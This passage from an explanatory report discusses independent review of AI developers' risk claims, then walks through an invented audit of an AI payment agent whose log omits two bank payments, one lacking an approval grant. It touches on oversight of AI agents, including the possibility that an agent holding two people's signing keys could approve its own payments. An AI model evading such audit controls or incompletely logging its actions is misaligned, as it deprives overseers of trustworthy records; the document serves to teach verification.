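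In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An independent review should allow a reviewer to accept the main conclusion, as METR did, while disagreeing with part of the account behind it.

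Accounting firms don't publish their working papers, so withholding evidence does not by itself make METR's work weaker than a conventional audit. Conventional auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, whereas METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of the company's models for the assessment. But PCAOB inspectors can examine an accounting firm's files on a public-company audit, and no comparable body inspects METR's, so readers have to trust METR that the redacted evidence supports its conclusions.

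The lack of settled criteria is a bigger problem. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redacting such evidence is worse for readers than redacting a record with only one interpretation, because they cannot judge whether METR chose the best interpretation.

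*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to speak of "auditing" AI developers because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider can clearly verify or refute. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner faced with a claim that lacks these qualities should doubt whether suitable criteria exist. METR's assessment is therefore better understood as expert judgement based on unusual access than as an assurance engagement.

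METR's disclosures about redactions have improved. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. METR tried to mark where such evidence had influenced its conclusions, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. The November assessment describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions, in the table or in the text.

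Anthropic and METR could also seal the evidence that METR examined and publish the Merkle root with the assessment, without revealing any secrets. If Anthropic later gave a second evaluator access, that evaluator could confirm that it had the same files and test whether it reached the same conclusion. The seal would not reveal any requests that Anthropic had declined, so METR would also have to publish a count of those.

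## A worked audit of a payment agent

An invented example shows how these methods fit together. A wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent's log lists 4,096 payments for July to September 2026, but the bank's log lists 4,098 from the client identifier it issued to the agent. The wholesaler's lender wants an independent report on these payments, but the wholesaler doesn't want the auditor to see its whole supplier list or the prices it pays. In *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, Bramwell (2026) reports on a real trial by BILL, Visa and Billtrust in which agents start and complete approved invoice payments.

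### The claim and the decision rule

The wholesaler tells its lender that "every payment is authorised and double-checked". Before looking at any records, the auditor and the wholesaler agree on a version of this claim that the auditor can test.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | PAY-4, version 2. Before each payment, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the payee's account and a maximum amount. Grants expire after 90 days. For each payment above $10,000, one person must also sign a review and a different person must sign an acceptance, both within five working days. |
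| Scope | All payments the bank received from the agent's client identifier from 1 July to 30 September 2026, by the bank's clock |
| Records and writers | Payment log, written by the agent's harness; bank log, written by the bank; grant log, written by the authorisation server, which a separate identity team runs; review log, written by the finance department's system |
| Decision rule | The same three verdicts as for P-7, so one payment that breaks PAY-4 contradicts the claim |

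Defining the scope by client identifier avoids an argument about who made a payment. If an employee copied the agent's credential and used it, the payment would still be in scope. A purchase that the agent made with a company card would be out of scope, and the auditor should tell the lender this. The threshold applies to each payment separately, so the agent could pay a $12,000 invoice in two halves without triggering a review.

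Existing standards can express a grant like this. *RFC 9396*, an extension to OAuth by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, gives the example of a request to pay €123.50 to "Merchant A" at a specified account. Open Banking UK's *Domestic VRP consents* describes a permission for repeated payments that sets a limit for each payment and each period, and can also fix the payee's account. The customer's bank holds that record, so it is more independent than a grant log kept inside the wholesaler. In this worked example, however, the bank checks only the agent's credential, so a payment can go through without a grant.

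PAY-4 requires two people because giving an AI system access to email, purchasing and payments can concentrate a company's financial controls in one identity, as PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns.

### Sealing the log and matching it to the bank's

The wholesaler salts each field of its 4,096 log entries separately and sends the auditor the entries' Merkle root on 5 October. It does the same for the grant and review logs.

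The auditor then asks the bank directly how many payments it received from the agent's identifier. The auditor does not mention 4,096, because *AS 2310*, the PCAOB's US standard on confirmations, notes that a blank form may produce more reliable evidence than a request to confirm a figure the company has supplied. The bank reports 4,098 payments.

To find the difference, the wholesaler and the bank compute a keyed hash, or tag, of the bank's payment reference, the payee's account and the amount in cents for each payment. Without the reference, two payments of the same amount to one supplier would have the same tag. The wholesaler seals its tags as a field in the log and opens that field in all 4,096 entries, so it cannot give the auditor tags from a different list.

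All 4,096 of the wholesaler's tags match tags from the bank, but two of the bank's tags have no match. A wrong amount in the agent's log would have left one unmatched tag on each side, so the payments behind these two tags must be missing from the log.

### Two payments missing from the agent's log

With the wholesaler's permission, the bank shows the auditor only those two payments. One was $6,200 to a haulage company on 14 August, and the other $8,750 to a packaging company on 2 September. Neither was near the start or end of the quarter, so a difference in dates cannot explain why they are missing.

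The auditor must next check whether each payment had a grant. For the haulage payment, the wholesaler can open grant 2207, which a manager approved on 13 August for the haulage company's account, with a maximum of $6,500. The payment therefore complied with PAY-4, although the agent's log omitted the grant.

Establishing that the packaging payment had no grant takes more work:

1. Grants last 90 days, so one approved as early as 4 June could have covered the payment. The auditor needs the grant log from that date until the payment on 2 September.
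2. The authorisation server numbers its grants in sequence and lodges the latest number and root with an outside timestamping company every hour. The auditor checks that all 1,412 grants from the period are present and match those checkpoints.
3. The server supplies a keyed hash of the payee's account for each grant, and the bank supplies one for the packaging company's account. None of the 1,412 matches.

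The wholesaler has little reason to hide a grant that would clear it. It has more reason to create one afterwards and backdate it to August, but the hourly checkpoints would expose that.

The packaging payment contradicts the claim for the whole quarter. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that this verdict is correct in every history that fits the records, provided the independent records are accurate and the grant log is complete. The verdict holds even if a manager approved the payment by telephone, because PAY-4 requires a grant. It does not mean that the payment was fraudulent, and the packaging company may well have been owed the money.

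Two of the 4,098 payments are missing from the agent's log. This is a separate finding, because it would be a record-keeping failure even if both payments had had grants. The harness may have crashed after sending the instruction, or somebody may have removed the entries before the wholesaler sealed the log. The seal doesn't show which happened, so the auditor has to examine the harness and question the people who run it.

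The omissions also make the log less reliable for actions the bank does not record. If the agent can change suppliers' account details, for example, the auditor should look for an independent record of those changes before relying on the log for them.

### Drawing a sample after the root is fixed

Suppose that the haulage and packaging payments had never occurred. The bank lists 4,096 payments and every tag matches. This is good evidence that the agent's log is complete for the claim, but nobody has yet compared the payments with their grants. The wholesaler offers to open 59 payments, together with their grants and invoices.

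The auditor has to choose the 59 after receiving the root. If the wholesaler knew the selection earlier, it could correct those entries before sealing the log. Colorado uses the same order for election audits. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023), counties upload hashed voting records by the tenth day after an election. On the thirteenth day, people at a public meeting roll a ten-sided die at least 20 times, and the resulting number determines which ballots the counties check.

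The auditor could roll dice too, but the lender would have to trust the auditor's account of the result. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) instead uses a public randomness beacon, a network of computers that jointly publishes an unpredictable number every three seconds. The auditor and the wholesaler agree in advance to use the first number published after noon on 12 October. A fixed formula turns that number and the root into a list of 59 entries, and anyone who has the number and the root can check the list.

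A dishonest company could still prepare several roots by changing the salts or the order of the entries, then present the one with the most favourable sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect when an auditor examines 10 per cent of 1,000 records, ten of which are bad. With one root, the sample has a 35 per cent chance of missing all ten, but a company that secretly tries five roots has an 88 per cent chance of finding a clean sample. In the example, the auditor prevents this by accepting only the root received on 5 October. For outsiders who don't trust the auditor, Karamuk and colleagues propose several independent servers that each register only one root under an agreed name, though they tested this only with servers on a local network.

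### Why 59 clean records are not proof

All 59 payments turn out to have valid grants. If 5 per cent of all the payments lacked one, each random draw would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a compliant payment. The chance that all 59 draws did so would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

This is below 5 per cent, so the auditor can rule out an exception rate of 5 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence. With 58 records, the formula gives 5.1 per cent, which is just too high. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, has nearly the same example. It says that 60 records without an exception may be enough for a tolerable rate of 5 per cent.

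The formula is slightly cautious because it assumes that the auditor could draw the same payment twice. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a paper on a system for checking outsourced AI training, gives the exact formula for draws without repeats. If k of N records are bad and the auditor draws s, the chance of missing all the bad ones is C(N − k, s) / C(N, s), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Five per cent of 4,096 is 204.8, so at least 205 payments would have to be bad to reach that rate. With 205 bad payments, the exact chance of missing them all is about 0.047.

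"95 per cent confidence" does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that every payment had a grant. It means that if the exception rate were 5 per cent or more, a sample this clean would occur less than one time in 20. The result is compatible with as many as 204 payments without grants, and the sample is very poor at finding rare violations:

| Payments without a grant, out of 4,096 | Chance that a sample of 59 includes at least one |
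|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 205 | 95% |

The auditor would need to draw 3,892 of the 4,096 payments to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single bad one. The sample therefore supports the conclusion that fewer than 5 per cent of payments lacked a grant, but it cannot settle whether every payment had one.

Such a small sample is also a weak deterrent. By Karamuk and colleagues' formula, the penalty for one improper payment would have to be at least 68 times the gain to deter someone who expects only this check.

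The wholesaler must be able to open all 59 records. Under AS 2315, an auditor ordinarily counts a selected item as a deviation if it cannot be tested, and the AUASB, Australia's audit standard-setter, has a similar rule. Otherwise, a company could hide bad payments by losing their records. Even one exception would weaken the result. If 5 per cent of payments were bad, a sample of 59 would contain no more than one bad payment about 20 per cent of the time. To tolerate one exception at the same confidence, the auditor would have had to plan for 93 records.

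The auditor may also want to examine payments that look suspicious, such as the first payment to a new supplier. Xia and colleagues found that concentrating on unusual records cut the median time for a complete audit by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests, but increased it by 38 per cent when the violations looked normal. The auditor should examine suspicious payments in addition to the 59 random ones, not in place of any of them, because the calculation holds only for random draws.

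To support the original claim, the auditor has to check all 4,096 payments. A program could do most of this without showing anyone the prices. It would match each payee's keyed hash to a grant, check the dates, and verify a zero-knowledge proof that the amount was within the grant's maximum. Constructing each proof was estimated earlier to take roughly 12 milliseconds, so constructing them for the whole quarter would take less than a minute. The bank would also have to vouch for every hidden amount, which may be harder to arrange. The sample would still be useful for work that needs a person, such as checking that the invoices are genuine.

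### One hidden amount

One of the 59 payments went to a supplier whose contract forbids the wholesaler from revealing the price, even to an auditor. The grant's $9,000 maximum is not secret. The bank signs a commitment to the amount it paid, and the wholesaler produces a range proof that the committed amount is between zero and $9,000.

The proof shows that the payment was within its grant. It also shows that the payment was below the $10,000 threshold, so PAY-4 did not require a review. The auditor learns nothing else about the amount. The bank's signature links the committed amount to the real payment.

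If the bank cannot sign commitments, the simplest alternative is for the auditor to view the payment on the bank's secure website. AS 2310 lists this method for verifying information about a company's cash account. Because the auditor would see the price, the wholesaler would first need the supplier's consent.

### One disputed review

The bank reports that 310 of the payments exceeded $10,000. AS 2315 advises that sampling generally does not suit controls that depend mainly on segregation of duties, so the auditor checks all 310. The finance system replaces each staff number with a keyed hash that stays the same throughout the audit. For every payment, the hashes for the reviewer and the accepter differ, and both signatures are valid and on time. The auditor also checks who can issue signing keys and tests whether the agent can use any of them, because an agent with access to two people's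 keys could sign as both reviewer and accepter.

A warehouse manager then disputes one of the reviews. The wholesaler paid $48,600 for 60 pumps, but the manager says only 40 arrived. The review record contains a valid signature and the hash of a nine-page file that the reviewer saw. Neither shows whether the reviewer should have approved the payment.

The auditor appoints an inspector who understands purchasing and has signed a confidentiality agreement. The inspector reads the file on the wholesaler's premises, keeps no copy, and answers two questions agreed beforehand: whether the file is the one the reviewer saw, and whether it supported the payment. A member of the finance department is present when the inspector opens the file. Colorado takes a similar precaution by having at least two people from different parties retrieve each selected ballot or watch its retrieval.

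The file's hash matches the review record, and the delivery note on page six lists 40 pumps, so the reviewer had evidence of a $16,200 overpayment but approved the invoice. The poor review does not contradict the claim, because PAY-4 requires a signed review but sets no standard for its quality. The auditor reports the poor review separately, without naming the supplier, and asks for a random sample of other review files to find out whether the mistake was isolated.

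### What each step disclosed and proved

The lender sees only the auditor's report. The table covers both versions of the case, but the sample, range proof and review checks belong to the version without the two extra payments.

| Step | Who saw what | What it proved | What still rested on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed root | The auditor saw one hash and the number of entries | The wholesaler did not change the entries after 5 October | That the entries were true when sealed |
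| Log matching | The auditor saw 8,194 tags but not the key | The bank had two payments that the agent's log lacked | That the bank's log was accurate and complete |
| Two missing payments | The auditor saw their payees, amounts and times | Both came from the agent's client identifier | That nobody else had used the agent's credential, if the question is who made them |
| Grant search | The auditor saw 1,412 payee hashes and one opened grant | The haulage payment had a grant, and the log held none for the packaging payment | That the server recorded every grant it issued and hashed the payees correctly |
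| Random sample | The auditor saw 59 payments, with one amount hidden | Fewer than 5% of payments lacked a grant, at 95% confidence | That the other 4,037 payments complied, if anyone relies on the sample for the full claim |
| Range proof | The auditor saw a commitment and the $9,000 maximum | The hidden amount was within the grant | That the bank committed to the amount it paid |
| Review signatures | The auditor saw signatures and hashed staff numbers for 310 payments | Different staff accounts signed the review and the acceptance | That each person controlled only their own key |
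| Human inspection | The inspector saw one nine-page file | The reviewer's file did not support the full payment | The inspector's competence and discretion |

Several rows depend on evidence from the bank, so an error in that evidence would damage more of the audit than an error in the agent's log. The auditor could reduce this dependence by asking a few suppliers to confirm what they received.

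### Records to prepare beforehand

The wholesaler could not have created most of this evidence after the quarter ended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers also log an agent's rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. These could help to explain the packaging payment, but they are likely to contain more confidential data than the audit needs, so the wholesaler should store them separately and delete them sooner. For the audit itself, it should have prepared:

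- **A written claim**, with the policy version, scope, record writers and decision rule
- **A client identifier at the bank** that only the agent uses, and a list of everyone who can obtain its credential
- **One payment reference** that appears in the agent, bank, grant and review logs
- **Numbered grants** that name the payee's account, maximum amount and expiry date, with hourly checkpoints held outside the company
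- **A payment log with salted fields**, which records failed and refused payments as well as completed ones
- **Separate signed records of review and acceptance**, with the exact material that the reviewer saw
- **An agreement with the bank** to answer the auditor directly, compute matching tags and, if possible, sign commitments to amounts
- **Terms for a human inspection**, including who may read a disputed file and what they may report
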